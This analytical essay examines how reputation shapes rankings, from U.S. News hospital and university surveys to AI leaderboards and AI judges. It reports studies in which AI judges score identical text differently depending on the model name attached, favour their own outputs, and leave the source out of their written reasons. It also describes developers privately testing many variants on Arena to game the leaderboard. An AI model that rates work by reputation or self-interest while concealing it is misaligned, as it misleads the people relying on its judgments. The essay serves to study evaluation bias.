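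The table helps settle an argument between Sehgal and the magazine. Avery Comarow, who edited the rankings, conceded in the comments on Running a Hospital that reputation was the major factor at the top of each list, but maintained that it mattered less further down. In orthopaedics, 12 of the top 50 hospitals had no reputation score and another 8 had scores below 1%. His successor, Ben Harder, later made a stronger claim, which Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Searching for the best hospitals*, that more than five out of six ranked hospitals would have been in the top 50 on objective measures alone. Both sides can be right. Reputation decided which hospitals came first, the position people remember, but objective data mostly decided which ones got onto the list.

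### A reputation for what?

Comarow defended the survey on the grounds that specialists know which hospitals give the best care. According to MedCity News's *Like it or not, reputation is key to America's Best Hospitals* (2010), he called it a form of peer review and said it asked about patients with the most serious or difficult problems. He also said its results changed little from year to year, which he took as a sign that doctors generally agree. Stable agreement is evidence that the survey is reliable, but it doesn't show that the survey measures quality of care, because doctors could also agree for years about which hospitals are famous.

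(Comarow also objected that the survey covered 600 physicians per specialty, not the 250 in Sehgal's study. Both numbers may be right. RTI sent the survey to 200 physicians per specialty each year and combined three years, and in 2011–13 only 37% replied.)

Prasad and Goldstein offer the best evidence that reputation reflects something real. For the same 50 cancer hospitals, they collected 11 measures of research over five years: the number and value of National Cancer Institute grants, the clinical trials each hospital registered or published at each phase of testing, and the standing of the journals that published them. Each measure alone explained 41% to 80% of the variation in reputation, and all 11 together explained 93%.

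With 11 measures and only 50 hospitals, some of that fit must be luck, but the usual correction for the number of predictors lowers it only to about 91%. Skew is a bigger concern. Three quarters of the hospitals had reputation scores of 7% or less, so most of the variation comes from a few hospitals with high scores. A formula can explain nearly all of it by predicting those few scores well, even if it ranks the other hospitals badly. The research measures are also totals, not adjusted for hospital size, so they may partly reflect size.

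Even taken at face value, the result supports the survey only as a measure of research. The survey asked which hospitals give the best care, but the answers followed which ones run the most trials. Prasad and Goldstein did not assess care, and they warn readers not to conclude that the rankings are valid or useful. Their finding fits Sehgal's explanation, in an interview with Becker's Hospital Review, that doctors judging a distant hospital know mostly about its size, research, training and marketing. Both studies can be correct, because reputation can follow research closely and still be nearly unrelated to death rates among hospitals on the same list.

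Defending the survey requires showing that hospitals with more research also treat patients better, which may well be true. *Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients* (2024) compared 13,650 matched pairs of colon cancer patients, with one patient in each pair treated at a ranked hospital and the other at an unranked one. Within 30 days, 2.1% of patients at ranked hospitals had died, compared with 3.7% at unranked hospitals. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the figures were 7.6% and 11.8%. This supports the magazine's claim that its list is most useful for difficult cases. It is weaker evidence about reputation, because U.S. News also uses death rates to choose the ranked hospitals. An earlier study by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Validity of hospital rankings* (2010), found that most of the top 50 hospitals had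 good survival rates after heart attacks, but a few had higher death rates than hospitals that were not on the list.

Relying only on the objective measures also has drawbacks. Hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots find more clots, so careful hospitals can look worse. Death rates depend on how many deaths the statisticians expected, which depends on how hospitals describe their patients. In *The upside of hospital rankings far outweighs the downside* (2012), Wachter, a professor of medicine, complains of a "coding arms race" in which hospitals record every possible illness to raise the expected number. One consultant suggested writing "functional quadriplegia" for a patient who was just bedbound. A survey of specialists avoids these particular problems. Harder has argued that it also captures differences that the data miss, such as how complex a hospital's cases are. That is possible,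 but when a hospital's reputation differs from its data, the reputation could equally be wrong, and the survey gives no way to tell.

### What U.S. News changed

U.S. News first tried to reduce reputation's influence without changing its weight much. It had cut the weight from a third to 32.5% in 2009 to make room for patient safety data. In the 2010–11 edition, RTI began taking logarithms of the survey scores to make them less skewed. RTI says this slightly reduced reputation's overall impact.

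The 2013–14 formula converted the percentage of specialists who named a hospital into a score, but in RTI's own examples the conversion did not narrow the gap between hospitals. A hospital named by 10% of specialists scored 29 and one named by 60% scored 81, so a gap of 50 points became 52. Because a weighted average adds up points, the more famous hospital kept its whole lead. Reputation alone still accounted for 86% of the variation in that year's cancer scores, while survival and patient safety accounted for 8% each.

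A second change had a larger effect. Until 2012, the hospital with the highest reputation score received all 32.5 points available for reputation. From the 2012–13 edition, a converted score of 80 out of 100 earned only 80% of those points, or 26. This shrank the differences between hospitals on reputation and so reduced its effective weight, although its nominal weight stayed the same.

That same year, Johns Hopkins Hospital lost the first place it had held for 21 years, and Wachter attributed the upheaval partly to a cut in reputation's weight. RTI said it had not cut that weight, so a reader who looked only at the stated weight would have expected no change in the ranking. But RTI had rescaled the survey scores, and had also changed how it weighted hospital resources and how hospitals earned points towards the Honor Roll, the overall list that Hopkins had led. The published result doesn't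 show which of these changes moved Hopkins out of first place.

U.S. News then made larger cuts to the nominal weight of expert opinion. It lowered that weight to 27.5% after the 2013–14 edition and doubled the weight of patient safety to 10%. In 2023, it lowered the weight of expert opinion again, to 12% or 15% depending on the specialty, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *US News shares changes to hospital rankings ahead of August release*. By the 2025–26 edition, the standard formula gave 45% to outcomes, 35% to resources, 15% to expert opinion and 5% to patients' experience, according to Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research firm.

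In August 2026, U.S. News dropped the survey from cardiology and raised the weight of outcomes there from 45% to 80%. The top eight heart hospitals were the same eight as the year before, Harder told Healthcare Innovation for *Hospital Rankings According to U.S. News*. The famous hospitals evidently do well on outcomes too. But the unchanged top eight doesn't show that the survey was right, because by 2025 the survey made up only 12% of the score, and removing it could hardly have changed the top of the list unless the other scores were very close.

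The ranking changed more lower down. Southwick (2026) reports in *More small hospitals recognized among U.S. News Best Hospitals of 2026* that twice as many hospitals with fewer than 200 beds made the Best Hospitals list as a year earlier. Harder says that some of them have no national reputation but get excellent results. U.S. News also stopped counting the number of patients in cardiology, a measure that had favoured large hospitals, so the survey was not the only thing that had held small hospitals back.

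US News still ranks hospitals in ophthalmology, psychiatry and rheumatology solely by their reputation among experts, according to Advisory Board's *US News unveils this year's list of top hospitals* (2026). RTI explained in 2013 that few patients die in ophthalmology and psychiatry, and that too few stay in hospital for rheumatology to give reliable death rates. Readers can at least tell what these three rankings measure, which was harder with an index that was nominally two thirds objective.

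### When rankings shape reputations

University rankings often give reputation more weight than U.S. News now does. When the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES) published its first world ranking in 2004, a survey of academics made up 40% of the score and a survey of employers another 10%. Quacquarelli Symonds (QS), which compiled the early THES rankings, now publishes its own. Its 2026 edition gave 30% of the weight to academics' opinions and 15% to employers'.

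*A Longitudinal Analysis of University Rankings* (Selten, Neylon and colleagues, 2020) examined what the QS ranking and two other global rankings measure. It used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why indicators rise and fall together. Most indicators reflected just two traits, reputation and research performance. Teaching did not emerge as a separate trait, though students probably care about it most. Survey indicators may group together partly because they are all surveys, so the reputation factor may not be a real property of universities. Still, the result counts against reading the rankings as measures of overall quality.

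Surveys have a further problem if raters have already seen the ranking, because they may anchor on it. Anchoring means starting from a number one has just seen and adjusting too little. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. *Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2010) studied this effect with the first three THES rankings.

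The first THES ranking was a natural experiment, because academics who answered the 2004 survey could not have seen it and those who answered in 2005 could. Bowman and Bastedo had data for 197 universities. THES averaged its survey results over several years, so they first calculated each year's score. For example, a university with 70 in 2004 and a two-year average of 75 must have scored 80 in 2005. They then tested whether a university's overall rank predicted its next survey score, after controlling for its previous survey score.

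Bowman and Bastedo conclude that the first overall ranking of universities, in 2004, set an anchor for later reputation surveys, and that later rankings added little to it. Among universities with the same survey score in 2004, one that ranked a standard deviation higher overall scored 0.35 standard deviations higher in the 2005 survey. The 2004 ranking still had an effect of 0.20 on the 2006 survey, while the 2005 ranking had practically none, at 0.01. The 2004 survey did not predict the 2005 ranking once they had allowed for the 2004 ranking.

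The ranking could also have predicted the next survey even if no academic had read it, because a survey measures reputation imperfectly and the overall ranking contained other clues to reputation, such as employers' opinions and citations. But that should have happened in the second year as well, and it did not. This explanation works only if the first survey was much noisier than the second, which is possible, since survey scores did become more consistent from one year to the next. Anchoring looks more likely, but three years of one ranking cannot establish how large the effect is. Bowman and Bastedo go too far in saying that rankings drive reputation, "not the other way around", because reputation made up half of this ranking.

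In U.S. News' law school rankings, a school's rank predicted changes in its academic reputation the following year, and the two grew closer over time. Undergraduate rankings had a similar effect in their early years. Sehgal suspected that the same happens with hospitals, where a high ranking improves a hospital's reputation, which then supports its ranking the next year.

An invented example shows why this matters for judging a ranking. A university scores 80 for reputation and 40 for performance, and its published index is the average, 60. Suppose that each year raters move a fifth of the way from their old opinion towards the published index, and that performance never changes. After ten years, reputation has fallen to 54 and the index to 47. The gap between the survey and the index has shrunk from 20 points to 7, although raters have learned nothing about the university except its rank.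 A publisher could present this growing agreement as proof that experts endorse the ranking, when the raters were only following it. The performance figure might also be a poor measure of quality, in which case the raters' opinions would absorb its errors too.

A survey taken after a ranking is published is therefore not independent evidence for it, and the same is true of a survey of software developers who have already seen an AI leaderboard. Opinions collected before the first publication avoid this problem, but a publisher can collect them only once. Bowman and Bastedo suggest asking academics about departments in their own field, where they know enough not to rely on a general ranking. But the people who know a university best often work for its rivals. Newspapers obtained the forms that several American university presidents and senior administrators had filled in for U.S. News, and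 some of these officials appeared to have marked competitors down to help their own institutions.

Reputation can also affect an index that contains no survey, through the people who choose its formula. In 1999, a small change to U.S. News' undergraduate formula moved the California Institute of Technology from ninth place to first. Universities and the public objected so strongly that U.S. News went back to its previous method the next year. The new formula may have been worse, but if publishers reconsider their methods only when an unexpected name comes first, the formulas that survive will be those that confirm existing reputations.

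## Does a model's reputation change how people and AI judges rate it?

A model's reputation changes how both people and AI judges rate it, but the size of the effect varies widely with what they are rating and how. Data on hospitals and universities could only suggest a reputation effect, because famous institutions differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Researchers can test for the effect directly with an AI model by changing only what they tell raters about it.

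### People who think they are using another model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six models and misled two thirds of them about which one it was. The models came from two families, GPT and Claude, with a weak, a middling and a strong model in each. The GPT family, for instance, consisted of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each participant first saw a page introducing a model from the right family, with its name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The model on the page could be weaker or stronger than the one they then used:

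| Model used | Described as weak | Described as middling | Described as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middling | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Strong | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Participants worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny acronyms. Before and after the session, they rated the model's intelligence from 1 to 7, and its usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5.

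| Average rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |

Underselling accounted for most of the gap in intelligence ratings. The undersold group's ratings were clearly lower, while those of the oversold and matched groups did not differ significantly. How often people used chatbots did not detectably change the effect.

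(One detail of the paper is puzzling. Its account of the procedure puts the first ratings before the introductory page, in which case the page could not have affected them. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large between randomly assigned groups, and elsewhere the researchers describe the opposite order, so this is probably a slip.)

After the session, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. The gap narrowed but did not close, and the paper reports no significance test for the remaining difference. The groups also used different models, with two thirds of the oversold participants using the weakest in the family and two thirds of the undersold using the strongest. If the remaining gap is real, it probably understates the lasting effect of the description, because the oversold group had worse models on average. Comparing people who used the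 same model under different descriptions would give a cleaner estimate.

### Did the description change the work?

The researchers had GPT-5 grade what each participant submitted. A step up in the model's true tier raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations. A step up in how the model was described, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero. Morabito and colleagues conclude that quality depended only on the model's true capability. The effect of capability is well supported, but the estimate for the description is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.276 implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the description could have had almost as much effect as the model.

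The description did change how people worked, at least on the acronym task. The oversold group sent many short commands in quick succession, while the undersold group wrote longer messages and built on the model's suggestions more often. The oversold group's final acronyms were also closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 versus 0.17 for the undersold group.

The paper's title is based on a different result, about why people changed their ratings. Changes in participants' ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence had almost no correlation with the quality of their work (−0.01 and 0.11, respectively). They correlated more strongly with whether the model had met participants' expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much confidence participants had gained in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

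The near-zero correlations between quality and the change in users' ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The model's true tier explained only about 7% of the variation in quality, a correlation of about 0.27, because quality also depends on the user and the grading. If users' ratings had moved exactly from the described tier to the true one, the change would have correlated with the true tier at √0.5, or about 0.71, because the described tier varied just as much. Multiplying the two correlations gives an expected correlation of only about 0.19 between quality and the change in ratings. With 162 people, the margin of error is about ±0.15, so the result for intelligence is compatible with users having noticed how good their model was. The result for usefulness is harder to explain that way.

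The strong correlations also call for some caution, because the same people reported both whether the model had met their expectations and what they thought of it. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions differed in scale, timing and subject. Those differences help, but someone in a good mood could still answer both more generously.

The grading was noisy too. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with those of human raters, but the human raters agreed with one another no better. The correlation was 0.48 for work done with Claude models and 0.18 for work done with GPT models. All participants did the acronym task last, so the stronger effects there may come from the task being open-ended or from the time participants had already spent with the model. A single session also cannot show whether a first impression survives months of daily use.

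### From named ratings to blind votes

Morabito and colleagues draw a much wider conclusion, that the preference data behind public leaderboards measures expectation management at least as much as it measures the models. Their experiment does not test this. Their participants saw a model's name and used only that model. On Arena, the best-known preference leaderboard, voters compare answers from two models whose names they can't see. A voter's expectations of AI in general apply equally to both answers, so they can favour one model only if the voter works out which model it is.

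The findings apply much more directly to surveys about named models and to ratings inside a product, where the user always knows which model is answering, than to blind votes. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding names or measuring expectations and adjusting for them, which implies that reputation affects blind votes less.

Leaderboards still contribute to the problem by shaping expectations. The reasoning and creativity scores on the introductory pages came from the models' percentile ranks on two Arena leaderboards, one for hard prompts and one for creative writing. People therefore rated a model highly before using it partly because it had ranked well in other people's votes. As with universities, people surveyed after seeing a ranking will tend to agree with it, whether or not it is right.

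Other experiments have disclosed or concealed whether an answer came from a person or an AI. In the field experiment reported in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers to popular questions, and only half of them learned where each answer came from. People generally preferred the AI answers, but much less so when they knew that an AI had written them. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and AI judges both trusted the same text more when it was labelled as human-written.

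Researchers disagree about whether reputation sways people or AI judges more. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models. Spotting a fallacy depends partly on logic, while trust is a looser judgment, so the different tasks may explain the disagreement. These studies concern the reputation of AI as a whole, which would lower all models' scores in a survey about equally. The reputations of particular models matter more for a ranking, and most of the evidence on those comes from AI judges.

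### False names on the same text

*BiasScope* (2026) uses the term "compassion fade" for an AI judge scoring identical content differently when it carries a well-known model's name.

The most dramatic evidence comes from Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles. All three then acted as judges, choosing the best post for each title and rating every post. They did this with no names on the posts, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. The table shows how often two of the judges chose their own posts:

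| Judge | No names | Own name | Rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% (as Gemini) |

The posts were identical in every column. Judges chose them more often under Claude's name and less often under Gemini's, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini chose its own posts far more often under a rival's name, which favouritism towards itself cannot explain, so this looks like an effect of the names' reputations.

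The largest shifts in these choices were about 50 percentage points, while ratings of the posts moved by at most 12. Choices can shift more than ratings because a choice records which post won but not by how much. If a judge rates one post 85 and another 83, taking three points off the better one because of the name attached to it reverses the choice. If most comparisons are that close, a small, consistent bias in the ratings can reverse most of the choices. A leaderboard that counts wins is therefore more sensitive to reputation than one that averages ratings, at least when the models are evenly matched.

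Thirty posts and three judges are too few for the exact percentages to mean much. Newer judges also seem less easily swayed. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Popov gave them four documents he had written and changed only the filename, which contained an AI model's name, a person's name or no name. Each judge scored each version 152 times. On average, the names moved scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The 12-point shift that Saraf and colleagues found would be 1.2 points on that scale.

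Better judges may explain only part of the difference. A filename is a subtler cue than a direct statement of who wrote a text, and Popov used human writing, while the earlier study used AI writing. In a small side test, he found that uploading a file affected the scores differently from pasting its text into the prompt.

Popov's averages also hide larger effects on individual texts, which partly cancel out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book excerpt 0.56 lower with Claude's name on it than with a rival's, but an exam answer 0.75 higher. A benchmark with hundreds of texts averages out much of this variation, leaving mainly the consistent part of the bias. A journal or employer that scores one document gets the full effect. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, Popov estimated that the consistent part made up a little over 60% of the variance due to names for the OpenAI and Google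 judges, but only about 18% for the Anthropic judge.

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to detect the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges consistently favoured text attributed to an expert, followed by text attributed to a human, an AI and an unknown source, but almost never mentioned the source in their written reasons. Publishing the judges' reasoning, as some benchmarks do, would therefore not reveal whether a model's name had affected its score, but swapping the names and scoring again would.

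### Self-preference is not reputation

The next result seems to contradict all this. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from American doctors, and then had the same eight models rank the answers. They were studying self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, and measured it for each answer as:

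self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive self-preference score means the model's own judge gave the answer a better rank than the other judges did. All the judges rank the same answer, so writing well does not by itself raise a model's score.

On the 200 questions tested both ways, judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions too high with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown. Showing the names therefore reduced self-preference by 0.094 positions (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). This is a surprisingly small change if names can swing choices by 50 points, and names would be expected to increase self-preference rather than reduce it.

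The formula explains much of the discrepancy, because it cancels out any effect that a name has on all judges alike. Take an invented answer from a famous model, and suppose that seeing the name makes every judge rank it one place higher:

| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank from the other judges | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Rank from its own model's judge | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Self-preference | 1.2 | 1.2 |

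The model moved up one place in the ranking because of its reputation, but the measure of self-preference did not change. The result from Ansari and colleagues therefore shows that names add little to self-preference, but names could still affect rankings.

Reputation could even explain the slight drop in self-preference when names were shown. With names hidden, Claude Opus 5 already ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, so seeing its name could hardly raise them further. The other judges had room to rank its answers higher, and if they did, its measured self-preference would shrink. Opus was the only judge with a statistically clear drop after correction for multiple tests. This explanation is speculative, but comparing each model's average rank with names hidden and shown would test it.

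If names don't cause self-preference, it must come from something in the answers, and Ansari and colleagues suggest style, formatting or habits of reasoning. Popov's second experiment fits this explanation for two of the three judges. With no names shown, the OpenAI and Google judges scored texts from their own developers' models 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while the Anthropic judge scored texts from its developer's models 0.28 points lower. Labelling a judge's own text with its own name rather than a rival's name added only 0.02 points for OpenAI and Anthropic and 0.16 for Google.

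Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated self-preference from reputation by removing the models' names and any writing whose style a judge could favour. Each of ten models picked 20 story ingredients, such as a character or an event, from the same list of 200, and the models then judged one another's selections. Without labels, judges showed no overall self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

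The researchers then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Neither label names a model, so no reputation is involved. They point out that Saraf and colleagues could not separate self-preference from reputation, because that study's labels were real model names. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges showed the effect. It was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and slightly negative for feasibility.

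Three separate influences can raise a score: a style the judge favours, a statement that the work is the judge's own, and a reputable name. Hiding names removes only the last two.

The words "your own selection" had a clear effect on self-preference, but real names in the medical study did not. One possible reason is that a judge can use a name to identify its own answer only if it has information about which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models pair names with positive and negative words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over its rivals in 90% to 98% of pairings. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, where the model was not given the instruction that it was ChatGPT, the figure was 51% to 53%, close to chance. When told that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

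Some of the medical judges may also have had no information about their own identity, though newer models may identify themselves more reliably than GPT-4o did. A simpler explanation is that Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had already scored almost equally, so differences in quality did little to offset the label's effect. The medical answers differed much more in quality.

### How reputation enters a composite

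Reputation affects a composite score most directly through surveys and ratings of named models. If a user survey has 20% of the weight, a famous name that adds 10 points to the survey score adds 2 points to the composite. The publisher can't hide the name of a model that people use every day, but it can ask what they expected before they used it and report the ratings with and without an adjustment for those expectations. Replacing the users with AI models would not help. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other developers' models named it in 15%.

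**AI judges that can see names** are easier to deal with, because removing the names takes almost no effort. The publisher has to remove them from the text, filenames and other metadata. If names remain visible, the effect on the total score depends on the judge's bias and the test's weight. On a test with 15% of the weight, a bias of 0.2 on a 10-point scale adds 0.3 points to a total out of 100, and a bias of 1.2 adds 1.8 points. The larger bias could reorder models that are only a point or two apart. Hiding names doesn't address self-preference. The usual remedy for that is a panel of judges from several developers, and a stricter one would be to leave out each judge's scores for its own developer's models.

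**Expert panels** are hard to blind when they grade whole companies, because a company's policies and public record identify it. Expertise also gives little protection against the influence of reputation. Popov cites an experiment in which academic referees found the same paper more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. A panel could still grade some evidence blind, such as a single test report with the company's name removed.

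**Recognisable style** can reveal a model's identity even when the publisher has hidden its name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, but that rule can't exclude votes from people who recognise a model's style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier, a program trained to sort texts by author, that identified with high accuracy which model had written an answer. It still worked when the researchers controlled the length and format of the answers, and its accuracy hardly fell when they shuffled the words. Even among four sizes of the same Qwen model, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

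People are probably much worse than a trained classifier at recognising the source of an answer from its style, and recognising it may not change their opinion. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists could tell human therapists' answers from AI answers at well above chance, but those who could tell them apart did not rate them detectably differently. This result only covers telling people from AI, and a voter who recognises a favourite model might behave differently.

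In a hypothetical example, two models are equally good, but voters who know which is which choose the more famous one 70% of the time. If all voters see the names, the famous model leads by 147 points on the Elo scale. If the leaderboard hides the names and only a fifth of voters recognise the models, the famous one wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54% of votes, a lead of 28 points. Hiding the names would remove about four fifths of the advantage, but the rest could still decide the order of two closely matched models. A leaderboard could estimate how many voters recognise the models by asking a sample of them to guess the names after voting.

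## What do human-preference leaderboards and user surveys measure?

Human-preference leaderboards measure which answers voters prefer on the questions those voters choose to ask. Arena, the main example, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena until January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the platform, promised a public dataset of 100,000 votes. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

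### From votes to scores

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's FAQ, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one contestant beats another:

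chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is 0.56, A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of its votes against B. The scores are the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which change after every vote and so depend on the order of the votes.

As in Epoch's index, two models can be compared through a third even if they were never matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

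The formula also implies that, for a model facing equally strong opponents, the score's standard error is roughly 347 ÷ √n points after n votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±22 points.

Arena removes some votes before calculating scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one filter for very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and another for users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into blind comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena now estimates and adjusts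 for both effects.

### Style and length

Voters tend to choose longer answers, so a developer may gain votes by making a model wordier. The research group that founded the platform introduced a correction called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

chance that A beats B = σ(difference in strength + style coefficients × style differences)

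Here σ is the same sigmoid function as in Epoch's index. LMSYS counted the length of each answer and its headers, lists and bold passages. It measured each difference relative to the total, so for length:

(A's length − B's length) ÷ (A's length + B's length)

A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict.

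Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while no other coefficient exceeded 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the differences to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong rival would win 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point lead.

Style control left ChatGPT-4o in first place, but Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. By August 2025 style control was evidently the default, since Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard, where style affected votes differently.

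The correction may also discount some real quality. A longer answer can win because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data whether voters prefer the explanation or the length. Showing voters long and short versions of the same answer would be a better test.

### Private testing and unequal sampling

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and release only the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, so both sides have a financial interest in this dispute.

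When a developer keeps the best of several scores, some of the gain is luck. The Cohere researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise.

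Estimates differ on how much a model's score rises when a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena puts the gain at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough check supports LMArena's figure for identical variants. The standard error after 3,000 votes is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 random results is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points.

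*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. But real variants also differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and voting adds a random error of 10, choosing the best of 27 would raise the published score by about 45 points. Of those points, 9 would be luck and would disappear with fresh votes after release, leaving 36.

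LMArena considers the lasting part legitimate because the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model, though "best" here means the model that wins the most votes. The platform said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. Willison objected that letting developers hide their other scores encourages them to game the ranking.

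Under its 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. It also removes a model if the released version differs from the one it tested. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but developers may still test several variants and withdraw the ones that score poorly without publishing their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

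Some models also appear much more often than others. In early 2025, the most frequently shown OpenAI and Google models were in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with 3.3% for the smaller developer Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It now gives more weight to votes on rarely shown models when calculating scores, so unequal sampling should not bias the scores directly.

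Some developers get more Arena data to train on than others. When the Cohere researchers raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The gain on the real leaderboard is therefore unknown, though ArenaHard uses the same kind of prompts as Arena and its results correlate very highly with Arena's.

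(The two sides disagree less than it seems about how much data open models received. LMArena disputes a figure of under 9%, which covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% that the paper gives for open-weight models makes 38.6%, close to LMArena's own 40.9%.)

### Voters who cannot check the answer

Preference votes reward correct answers only if voters can recognise them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025. The researchers used two AI models to mark answers to maths questions, and kept the 2,143 cases in which the two agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Voters made mistakes on precise calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

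In another 67% of cases, both answers were right, and voters still chose a winner 56% of the time. About 800 votes therefore chose between two correct answers, compared with about 490 in which correctness could have decided the result. So even in mathematics, most of the votes that separated models depended on something other than correctness, though it could still be something useful, such as a clearer explanation.

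These figures can be used to estimate how much accuracy raises a model's Arena score. Suppose Model A answers 90% of questions correctly and Model B answers 80%, and voters are otherwise indifferent between them. Voters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 74% of the time instead of 50%, so A's extra 10 percentage points of accuracy add 10% × 24%, or 2.4 points, to its win rate. A wins 52.4% of votes and leads by 17 points on the Arena scale. Halving the error rate therefore raises the score less than half as much as one standard deviation of extra length did in LMSYS's data. The comparison is rough because the length estimate covers all kinds of prompts and comes from an earlier year. The 17 points would also be somewhat higher if some voters who didn't choose the correct answer declared a tie.

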